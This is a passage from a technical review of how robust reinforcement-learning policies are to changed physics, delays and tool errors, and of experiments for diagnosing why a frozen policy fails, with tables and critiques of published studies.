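A recurrent policy could in principle detect that the pole responds sluggishly and adjust its pushes. Packer and colleagues included recurrent networks in their tests of fixed, random and extreme physics, but their results don't isolate this benefit.

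The closest comparison is A2C on CartPole, where the plain and recurrent networks did equally well with default physics. With changed physics, their results varied too much between runs to rank the two. The recurrent network also has more than 100 times as many weights, so even a clear gap would not have shown the effect of memory alone.

RL² agents use their memory to adapt to each environment. In this study, they mostly failed to learn the tasks even with default physics, so their results can't show whether memory helps when the physics changes.

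The results from Peng and colleagues' puck-pushing robot are more encouraging, because the recurrent policy succeeded more often than the plain one on the real arm. But this is weak evidence about memory without the two policies' scores under default physics. The recurrent policy may simply have been better at pushing pucks, as architecture A was at balancing poles.

### Smooth networks

A network $f$ has a Lipschitz bound $L$ if

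$$\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\| \le L\,\|x_1-x_2\| \qquad \text{for all inputs } x_1, x_2$$

With a Lipschitz bound of $L=4$, a sensor error of 0.1 can't change the output by more than 0.4. ERNIE encourages smoothness with a training penalty, whereas a Lipschitz-bounded network has the limit built into its layers, so the limit holds however the network is trained.

The one-line controller from the section on sensors and timing shows why this can help. Its Lipschitz bound is its gain, 0.9. When commands arrive one step late, the machine settles only if the gain times the motor's strength is between 0.2 and 1. Lowering the gain to 0.6 therefore raises the maximum motor strength the controller can handle from 1.11 to 1.67. But a bound below 0.2 is too tight, because the controller is then too weak to bring even the nominal machine back to its target.

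Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, found the same pattern in neural policies. They used PPO to train policies that swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. The best policy for this task switches abruptly between opposite torques, so a small measurement error can reverse the command. A policy with a Lipschitz bound of 4 earned almost the same nominal return as an unconstrained one (−157 compared with −153). When observations arrived 0.1 seconds late, only the bounded policy kept the pendulum upright.

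Averages over ten seeds and 1,024 simulated pendulums showed the same pattern as those runs of individual policies. Looser bounds made policies less robust to delays and to deliberately chosen observation errors. A bound of 3 was too tight and reduced ordinary performance.

This comparison is very close to a crossed experiment. The two kinds of network had similar numbers of weights and the same training loss, and all except those with a bound of 3 reached about the same nominal return. The researchers tuned the hyperparameters only for the unconstrained network, which if anything put the bounded ones at a disadvantage. This is good evidence that the architecture itself produced the better results under delay, at least on this task.

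#### The cost of a bound

How a network enforces its bound makes a large difference. Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weights by the most that the layer can stretch an input, which limits the whole network to the product of the layers' limits. The true maximum is often much lower, because the inputs that one layer stretches most are seldom the ones that the next layer stretches most, so the network has to be smoother than the bound requires. Cayley layers preserve the length of every input, which brings the network's true maximum closer to the bound. Sandwich layers, which the pendulum policies used, constrain the weights and activation function together and leave individual layers more freedom.

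Barbara and colleagues compared these designs on the video game Pong, with four seeds each. A perfect score is 21. The last two columns of the table give the smallest disturbance to the screen image that made the policy lose on average. A dash means the policy lost even without a disturbance.

| Network | Bound | Normal score | Random noise | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | None | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 |
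| Spectral normalisation | 20 | −18.7 | – | – |
| Spectral normalisation | 60 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 9.8 |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 |
| Cayley | 20 | 20.0 | 23.1 | 129 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 20 | 20.2 | 30.8 | 99.2 |

The Sandwich network with a bound of 20 matched the unconstrained network's normal score, but beating it took 1.6 times as much noise and an attack 5 times as large. The researchers computed the attacks separately for each network, which avoids the mistake of judging the Go transformer by an adversary trained against another network.

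An attack half as large as the one that beat the unconstrained network also beat the network with spectral normalisation and a bound of 60. This doesn't show that the constrained network was more fragile, because it normally won by only 1.2 points. A small loss of skill could turn its score negative, while the unconstrained network could lose 20 points first. When nominal performance differs, a threshold on the perturbed score has the same weakness as the perturbed score itself.

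Spectral normalisation's poor scores under normal conditions may also be partly due to the hyperparameters, which were the software's defaults for the unconstrained network. Networks with tight bounds learned more slowly, and the Sandwich network with a bound of 5 may not have finished learning.

#### What a bound guarantees about the return

Bukharin and colleagues prove that smoothness also limits the loss of return. Suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1, that sensor errors are no larger than $\epsilon$, and that moving the observation by a distance $d$ changes the action probabilities by at most $L_\pi d$ in total. The discounted return then changes by at most

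$$\frac{2L_\pi\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, this limit is $20{,}000\,L_\pi\epsilon$. The return always lies between −100 and 100, so the theorem is useful only if $L_\pi\epsilon$ is below 0.01. Most sensor errors shift a policy's action probabilities by more than that, so a smooth policy still needs testing. The theorem also covers only errors in the observations, and neither the pendulum nor the Pong experiment changed the physics.

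### Built-in physics

A network's structure can also come from mechanics. In *Articulated-Body Dynamics Network*, Shin, Ren and colleagues (2026) built ABD-NET, a policy network with a separate set of numbers for each part of a robot's body. Information flows from the feet and hands towards the torso, as in a standard algorithm for calculating how the mass of each part affects the motion of the whole body, but learned weights replace the actual masses.

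The researchers trained ABD-NET and five other policy networks with PPO, using the same critic and similar numbers of weights. They then froze the policies and made the robot's main body up to twice as heavy, or up to 1.5 times as heavy for the T1 humanoid. The table shows retention as a percentage, with a dash where the policy had not learned the task.

| Network | Humanoid | Hopper | Go2 | T1 |
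|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABD-NET | 91.1 | 62.4 | 82.4 or 96.2 | 81.1 |
| ABD-NET without its constraint | 59.8 | 56.3 | 77.4 | 51.6 |
| SWAT, a transformer | 88.9 | 29.7 | 81.4 | 53.4 |
| Ordinary graph network | 54.9 | – | 82.9 | 69.9 |
| Plain network | 78.4 | 55.4 | 66.5 | – |

ABD-NET had the highest retention on three of the four robots. Its retention on the fourth, the four-legged Go2, is 82.4% in one of the paper's tables and 96.2% in another. If the lower figure is correct, the ordinary graph network did slightly better on Go2, contrary to the paper's statement that ABD-NET was best on every robot.

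The networks did not perform equally well under nominal conditions. Across the Humanoid and Hopper tasks, ABD-NET's final normalised score was 0.97, compared with 0.71 for SWAT and 0.56 for the plain network. Dividing by each policy's own nominal score doesn't fully correct for this difference, because a robot that has only half learned to walk may already be close to falling, so extra weight topples it more easily. Go2 provides the fairest comparison because the networks learned about equally well on it, but it is also the robot with the inconsistent figure.

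The version of ABD-NET without the constraint provides better evidence. The full version's training loss includes a term that keeps the learned weights close to the structure of the physical algorithm. Removing this term and the matching network structure barely affected training on most tasks, but lowered retention under extra mass from 91.1% to 59.8% on Humanoid and from 81.1% to 51.6% on T1. A policy's retention can therefore fall by about a third with little change in its nominal score.

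This test removes the loss term and the structure together, so it still varies training along with architecture. Keeping the structure but dropping the loss term would show how much each contributes. The reported intervals come from 500 test episodes and don't measure variation between training seeds.

### Spiking networks

The units of a spiking network communicate in pulses. Each unit keeps a running total $m$ of its input and fires when the total passes a threshold. Between steps, part of the total leaks away:

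$$m_{t+1}=\beta\,m_t+\text{input}_t$$

At $\beta=1$ nothing leaks, and at $\beta=0.5$ half of the total remains after each step.

*Constraint Breeds Generalization* (Chen, 2025) compared spiking networks with a plain network and an LSTM on two tasks. In CartPole, where the maximum score was 200, the hardest test made the pole three times as long and seven times as heavy, made the pushes noisier and widened the range of starting positions. In LunarLander, where a craft must land gently, the hardest test added wind and turbulence, raised gravity and shrank the landing zone. All the networks had two layers of 256 units, and none of the policies learned during the tests.

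| Network | CartPole, training conditions | CartPole, hardest | LunarLander, training conditions | LunarLander, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 199.0 | 60.3 | 238.9 | 58.6 |
| LSTM | 169.0 | 127.0 | 220.0 | 26.9 |
| Spiking, $\beta=0.5$ | 195.5 | 182.1 | 217.9 | 121.4 |
| Spiking, $\beta=1$ | 199.9 | 186.4 | 229.1 | 125.0 |

On CartPole, the plain and spiking networks scored almost the same at first, but the spiking networks' scores fell far less as the environment changed. On LunarLander, the plain network led under the training conditions but scored less than half as much as the spiking networks on the hardest test. These differences are too large to be artefacts of the scoring.

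These results may partly reflect differences in training length. On CartPole, the spiking networks could train for up to 6,000 episodes and the others for up to 3,000. The plain network also converged after a median of 100 episodes, compared with 2,500 for the spiking network with $\beta=0.5$. If training ended at convergence, the spiking network trained for 25 times as many episodes.

A separate CartPole experiment removes this difference by training every network for 2,000 episodes. In one comparison, a plain and a spiking network both received observations that a simulated oscillator had turned into short signals. The plain network scored 192.8 under the training conditions and 74.5 on the hardest test, while the spiking network scored 169.4 and 106.1. Over ten runs, the spiking network's lead on the hardest test was about twice its standard error. Extra training therefore doesn't seem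 to explain all of the spiking network's advantage, although this lead is much smaller than the one in the main CartPole comparison.

Memory is another possible explanation, because the plain network in the main comparison saw only the current observation, while a spiking network carries its totals forward. The LSTM also has memory, and it did worst on the hardest LunarLander test, so memory alone isn't enough. The results support spiking networks more strongly than they support Chen's argument that the leak helps by discarding brief noise, because the networks with no leak had the highest scores on the hardest version of both tasks.

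The hardest CartPole test is easier than the standard one in at least one respect. A spiking network that had failed to learn kept the standard pole up for 8.4 steps and the long, heavy one for 15.4, probably because a long pole falls more slowly.

### Model size in tool-using agents

In ERNIE's results, wider networks do better, but all the networks tested are small. Findings on whether larger image classifiers are more robust wouldn't settle the question for larger policies, because a wrong action, unlike a wrong label, changes the next input.

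*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that act by calling software tools, such as a weather service. It has 199 tasks and 22 kinds of perturbation, including typing errors in the request, extra tools with the same name and misleading tool descriptions. To change the transitions, the researchers made the first tool call return an error, such as a timeout, and scored the model's next attempt. The table shows the three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba.

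| Model | Normal accuracy | Loss with tool errors | Accuracy with tool errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 67.3% | 29.3 points | 38.0% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 74.9% | 25.0 points | 49.9% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 75.4% | 37.7 points | 37.7% |

Normal accuracy rose with model size, but the largest model lost 8.4 points more than the smallest when tools failed. This erased the largest model's advantage, leaving the two almost equally accurate after an error. The difference in losses is only about 1.7 times its standard error if the two results are treated as independent. The middle model did best with errors, so the results don't show a steady trend with size.

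The effect of size also depends on the perturbation. When the researchers added confusing extra tools, accuracy fell by 17.1 points for the smallest Qwen3 model and 10.4 for the largest. Normal accuracy did not always improve with size, although Zhou and colleagues state that it did in every model family. In the MUA-RL family, it was 67.8% with 8 billion weights, 62.8% with 14 billion and 68.3% with 32 billion.

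The benchmark tests finished models and doesn't control how their developers trained them, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of size. Zhou and colleagues tested a network with 3 billion weights and three versions of it with further training, and the results show how much training can matter.

| Further training | Normal accuracy | Loss with tool errors | Accuracy with tool errors |
|---|---|---|---|
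| None | 60.8% | 23.7 points | 37.1% |
| Imitation of correct tool calls | 59.8% | 57.7 points | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, normal tasks | 63.8% | 31.5 points | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, perturbed tasks | 64.3% | 23.1 points | 41.2% |

All four versions have the same architecture and similar normal accuracy, yet they lose between 23.1 and 57.7 points. The losses of the three Qwen3 sizes differ by only 12.7 points. Reinforcement learning on normal tasks made the model more vulnerable to tool errors than it was before. Training on perturbed tasks avoided this, even though those tasks included no tool errors. If two models differ in both architecture and training, a difference in robustness this large could come entirely from the training.

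## Finding out why a policy failed

Comparing a frozen policy with a retrained one shows how much of a performance drop comes from brittleness, but not what makes the policy brittle. For example, it may have met unfamiliar states or relied on exact timing. Each cause calls for a different repair, so a tester needs experiments that can tell the causes apart.

| Suspected cause | Test | Result that supports it | Result that counts against it |
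|---|---|---|---|
| The task became harder | Train new policies in the changed environment | They also score low | They score about as well as before |
| Unfamiliar states | Start the frozen policy in states from failed episodes, but with nominal dynamics | It fails from them, although another policy can recover | It recovers |
| Memorised actions or exact timing | Shift the start slightly, then run both the policy and a replay of its recorded actions | Both fail | The policy copes and the replay fails |
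| Critic errors in training | Compare the critic's ranking of actions with measured returns | The ranking is wrong, and training with a better critic removes the failure | The ranking is right |
| Outdated memory | Clear the memory just after the change | Performance returns | Nothing improves |
| Outdated input scaling | Recompute the stored averages and keep the weights | Performance returns | Inputs stay within their training range |

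A positive result on one test doesn't end the search, since several causes can act together.

### Ruling out a harder task

Comparing the policy with the retrained reference is the most direct check. Another check, which takes less compute, is to make the task easier, so that added difficulty can't explain a drop in performance. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, using a set of modified Atari games called HackAtari. In one game, a chicken has to cross a road where all the cars have stopped.

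About 130 people each practised one original game, then played it and a modified version for 15 minutes each. They did better on the modified version in 13 of 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the ordinary deep-learning agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the other agents lost more.

Everyone played the modified version last, so practice may explain some of the human improvement. A change that is trivial for people, such as a new colour, may be hard for a network that learned from pixels. Retraining agents on the modified games would show how hard those games are for a network.

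### Placing the agent in chosen states

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) ran an early and unusually well-controlled study of this kind in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They rebuilt the Atari game Amidar so they could edit any position. The player walks along the lines of a grid, earns points the first time it crosses each line segment, and must avoid five enemies. The agent was an improved DQN.

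They sorted game states by how the agent could come to meet them:

- **On-policy states** are those the agent reaches by following its own policy from the normal start.
- **Off-policy states** are reachable, but only by playing differently. The researchers produced them by making the agent take 10 or 20 random actions, or by handing it games that people or other agents had begun.
- **Unreachable states** obey the game's rules, but no play from the normal start leads to them. An example is an opening board with one segment already filled.

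Filling a single segment could cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, even though it brought the board closer to completion. When the agent started from a random position or a few segments had been filled, it mostly stood still and often lost before crossing one segment.

To check whether the changes made the game harder, Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent under each one.

| Change before play begins | Reward of the agent trained with it, relative to the original agent in the normal game |
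|---|---|
| One line segment added | 94% |
| One enemy moved along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |
| One to four segments filled | 77% |
| Player starts at a random place | 90% |

The retrained agent reached 90% with random starts, so added difficulty explains little of the original agent's collapse there. The 14% for the agent trained without enemies is suspicious, because removing enemies should make the game easier. That agent probably failed to learn, and if so, its result is useless as a reference.

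Unfamiliar states are a better explanation. The states on which the agent did worst were also the farthest from its training states, as measured in the network's last hidden layer. This is only a correlation, but another result supports the explanation. When Witty and colleagues began each training episode with 50 random actions, exposing the agent to more varied states, its reward nearly doubled in all the unreachable conditions.

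#### Comparing states before and after a change

A tester can make a similar comparison in any environment by recording the states from nominal and changed episodes and measuring how far each state in the changed episodes lies from the nearest nominal one. Unfamiliar states that appear before the first bad action are better evidence of a cause than those at the end of an episode, which may be a result of the failure. Every falling pole, for example, passes through steep angles.

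The tester can then restart the frozen policy from those earlier states, once with nominal dynamics and once with changed dynamics. If the policy fails under both, the states alone are enough to cause failure. If it fails only under the changed dynamics, the way the environment responds matters too. The tester should also run a retrained policy or a planner from the same states, because recovery from some of them may be impossible.

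### Memorised actions and exact timing

The original Atari console had no source of randomness, so the same actions always led to the same game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that an agent could therefore score highly by memorising a good sequence of actions without learning to respond to the screen. The paper's remedy was sticky actions, which make the game repeat the agent's previous action in place of the new one, usually with probability 0.25 at each step.

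Replaying a policy's recorded actions without feedback tests directly for memorisation, but only if the conditions differ a little from those of the recording. In a deterministic game with an identical start, the replay reproduces the original score exactly, whether or not the policy used its observations. A small change is often enough to make a replay fail. In CartPole, the equation of motion implies that if a replay starts with the pole 0.001 radians from its original angle, the pole will fall after about 80 steps. A policy that uses feedback easily corrects such a difference.

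A replay can also succeed because the task requires little feedback. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) reports that action sequences generated without feedback did well on simulated running and walking, where good actions repeat in a regular cycle. In those tasks, a policy may respond well to its observations even if replaying its actions scores nearly as high.

In *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery*, Terpin and D'Andrea (2025) tested an agent on real hardware. It rotated a cylinder in a water channel to raise or lower the cylinder's drag, using measurements of the flow behind it. They recorded the agent's actions and replayed each recording five times, letting the water settle for 60 seconds before each run. The live policies raised drag by 25.5% and the replays by 23.2%. When the goal was to lower drag, the live policies reduced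 it by 32.4% and the replays by 32.1%.

Feedback may still play a role despite these results, because the settled water gave the live policy few disturbances to correct, and an average over an episode hides differences within it. Changing the flow speed partway through both the live and replayed runs would be a more demanding test. The replays also don't show that the agent could have learned without the flow measurements. In ten training runs without them, no agent learned to raise drag substantially, and the average increase was 1.8%.

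### The Breakout study

Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports a severe failure under sticky actions in Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Norton trained PPO agents on the deterministic game, keeping the image-processing layers at their random initial weights so that only the later layers could learn. Norton then ran the frozen policies with and without sticky actions, for 100 episodes each.

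| Seed | Training length (frames) | Score without repeats | Score with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 777 million | 350.6 | 25.6 |
| 0 | 853 million | 302.8 | 26.1 |
| 5 | 400 million | 221 | 130 |

The first trained layer has 64 units, and a unit counts as active if its average output exceeds 0.01. An average of 22.0 units were active without repeated actions and 21.7 with them, and Norton reports that the same units stayed active. Norton concludes that repeated actions left the representation intact and that the policy using it was fitted to deterministic play.

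The stable activity rules out the explanation that the units the policy needs stopped producing output. The readout (the layers that turn these units' outputs into actions) still received signals, but the resulting actions lost the ball. Those signals may not have been accurate, because a unit can keep the same average output while responding at the wrong moments.

Retraining the readout with sticky actions would test this. Norton ran a similar test, training all the later layers on seed 10's random features while gradually raising the repeat probability from 0 to 0.25. Three runs scored only 49 to 63. If the features had contained everything the policy needed, a new readout should have done much better, unless the training went wrong. Training may well have been the problem, because seed 5 scored 130 without any training on repeated actions. The game is still playable with repeats, since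 an agent that could also train its image-processing layers scored 298.

A policy can score high in the deterministic game and still fail almost completely under repeats, as seeds 10 and 0 did. Two seeds are too few to tell how often this happens, and seed 5 kept 59% of its score under repeats. Seed 5 also had different random features and about half as much training, so this comparison can't explain why it did better.

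The collapse doesn't prove memorisation either, because repeated actions also delay the paddle's response. The delay could cause failures in a policy that watches the ball but relies on exact timing. A single random pause at the start, followed by deterministic play, would help distinguish these explanations. A memorised sequence should fail after the pause, while a policy that follows the ball should cope.

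### Misjudged values

Witty and colleagues also compared the agent's value estimates with the returns it went on to earn. For a state $s$, the error is

$$\mathrm{VEE}_\pi(s)=\hat v(s)-v_\pi(s)$$

where $\hat v(s)$ is the estimate and $v_\pi(s)$ is the actual value under the policy. In the normal game, the errors were small and centred near zero. In off-policy and unreachable states, the agent always overestimated, and the errors were largest where it earned least.

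Part of this correlation is arithmetic. If the estimate stays at 10 while the actual return falls from 10 to 1, the error rises from 0 to 9, whatever caused the fall. A large error also doesn't always change the agent's choice. If the network estimates 12 and 11 for two actions worth 2 and 1, both estimates are 10 too high, but the agent still picks the better action.

A better test is to compare the critic's ranking of actions with the ranking by actual returns. To measure those returns, the tester puts the agent in a saved state, forces each of several actions in turn, lets the policy continue, and averages the returns for each action. In an actor-critic method, the critic's errors can affect the policy only through the actor's training, so the tester should run this test on copies of both networks saved during training. If the critic ranked actions wrongly in the states where the policy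 now fails, the tester should train again with a better critic and everything else unchanged. Only an improvement in the new policy would show that the critic's errors contributed to the failure.

### Memory, input scaling and brief retraining

A recurrent policy may fail after a change because its memory still reflects the old conditions. The tester can check this by clearing the memory just after the change. Clearing it can itself hurt performance, so the tester should also clear it at the same step in an episode without the change. The tester can also compare introducing the change at the first step with introducing it halfway through. A policy that copes only when the change is present from the start probably has trouble updating its memory.

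Suppose a policy scales its input by dividing the pole's angle by 0.02 radians, the angle's typical size in training. If a new sensor gives the angle in degrees, recomputing the divisor largely restores the inputs the network learned with. But if a heavier pole really swings 2.5 times as far, recomputing the divisor makes a lean of 0.1 radians look like the old 0.04, and the policy may push too weakly. Recovery after recomputing is therefore good evidence of a scaling fault, but continued failure doesn't rule one out. The tester should also check that the stored averages don't keep updating during a test that is meant to hold them fixed.

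Fine-tuning, a short period of further training, can help narrow down why a policy failed. If retraining only the last layer quickly restores performance, the earlier layers probably still provide useful information. This test needs an untrained network, given the same amount of training, as a control because the changed task may be quick to learn from scratch.

A policy's ability to handle a change without further training is different from its ability to relearn quickly. Witty and colleagues froze their agents' image-processing layers and retrained the rest for 25 million steps against enemies that moved by a new rule. The agents with more varied training, which had coped best with edited boards, didn't consistently do best after retraining.

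### From a failure to its cause

A failure under a particular change shows that the policy depends on something the change affected, but many different internal faults can make it drop the pole. Looking inside the network is of limited help. Blüml and colleagues describe earlier work showing that Pong agents use the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height, because the opponent always moves towards the ball. The agents' performance drops if the tester hides the opponent or makes it stand still while the ball approaches the agent. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network, don't reveal how the agent uses the opponent's paddle. They mark the ball and both paddles, so the agent seems to follow everything relevant.

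This intervention shows that the agent's success depends on the opponent's behaviour, which the map can't show. It doesn't fully establish how, because a motionless opponent is also unfamiliar to the agent. A sharper test would place the opponent's paddle at a false height and check whether the agent's paddle moves towards it. Such movement would be hard to explain by unfamiliarity alone.

Norton gives an even clearer example from Freeway, the road-crossing game. One agent had four active units and scored 22.0, and another had five and scored 20.8. When Norton switched those units off, the first agent still scored 21.9, while the second scored 0. The first had learned to do little more than press "up" constantly, so its active units had almost no effect on the score, though this could not be seen from their activity alone.

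#### Surface labels on ice

Explanations for surprising results need the same kind of test. In *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026) trained policies to steer a car, using a fast learned model of a detailed driving simulator. They then tested the policies in the simulator itself, on a track with seven patches of ice. Some policies received a correct label for the surface, asphalt or ice. The table shows how much of the track the car covered before it lost control, with standard deviations over ten drives.

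| Learned model used in training | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Physics equations with a learned correction | 28.8% ± 19.3 | 83.4% ± 15.4 |
| Transformer | 53.5% ± 14.2 | 58.7% ± 12.7 |

The extra information in the labels apparently made the policies worse. Gu and colleagues suggest that policies with labels learned responses suited to the learned model's inaccurate version of ice. Policies without labels had to react to the car's sideways velocity and turning rate, which made them more cautious and robust.

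The evidence for this explanation is weak. The 54.6-point gap in the first row is about seven times its standard error, but the 5.2-point gap in the second is smaller than its standard error. The ten drives don't measure variation between training runs, so one unlucky run could have produced the large gap. Gu and colleagues also didn't report how accurately their learned models predict motion on ice, although the explanation depends on those predictions being wrong.

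The steering data don't support the claim of greater caution. Without labels, the average change between successive steering commands was slightly larger in both rows (0.0122 compared with 0.0115, and 0.0242 compared with 0.0203). This evidence isn't decisive, because cars that lost control early covered less of the track, and speed would be a better measure of caution.

Two interventions would test the explanation. In one, the tester gives the labelled policy the label "asphalt" all the way round the track. If it then drives farther, its response to the ice label was doing harm. If nothing changes, the label doesn't affect its driving, and the explanation is probably wrong. In the other, the tester runs both policies inside the learned model, where the labels match the physics. If the explanation is right, the labels should do no harm there. If the labelled policy still does worse, it probably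 just learned badly.

### Detecting a change during operation

Monitoring software can sometimes detect that conditions have changed before a policy fails. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of fault, all with one DQN policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. Each fault began a third of the way through a 500-step episode. The table gives the probability that the best detector rates a faulty step as more unusual than a normal step from the same part of an episode. Guessing would give 0.5.

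| Fault | Best detector |
|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 0.999 |
| Motion scaled up | 0.927 |
| Engine command that sticks | 0.919 |
| Gradual change in motion | 0.869 |
| Late observations | 0.697 |
| Motion scaled up only when the main engine fires | 0.636 |

Late observations are hard to detect because each one looks normal by itself. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of late observations, even the best detector also flagged 85% of normal steps. Mittag and colleagues added the delays to recordings of normal flights, so the policy never reacted to them. A real delay would also disturb the flight, which might make it easier to detect.

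A detector that separates faulty steps from normal ones well can still raise the alarm too late. The detector that separated them best on average compares each movement with the predictions of learned dynamics models. It took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334 to raise the alarm, with the threshold set at its highest score on normal data. A detector based on statistics of recent observations took 49 steps.

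A fault detector's score can also mislead if the faulty and normal steps come from different parts of an episode. One detector scored 0.901 at telling late, faulty steps from early, normal ones. But it also scored 0.812 at telling late steps from early ones on flights with no fault, because a landing looks different towards its end. When the faulty and normal steps came from the same part of an episode, it scored 0.539, barely better than guessing.

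Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, monitored how well observations, actions and outcomes predicted one another in HalfCheetah. Their monitor detected 89.3% of changes, compared with 44.0% for monitoring reward, but they didn't measure false alarms on separate undisturbed runs. The monitor tracks four quantities and counts a detection if any of them strays three standard deviations from normal in any of about 700 overlapping time windows. Even with only the 120 non-overlapping windows, a single normally distributed quantity would cross that threshold by chance in about 28% of runs with no change. Some of the 89.3% may therefore be false alarms that happened to follow a real change.
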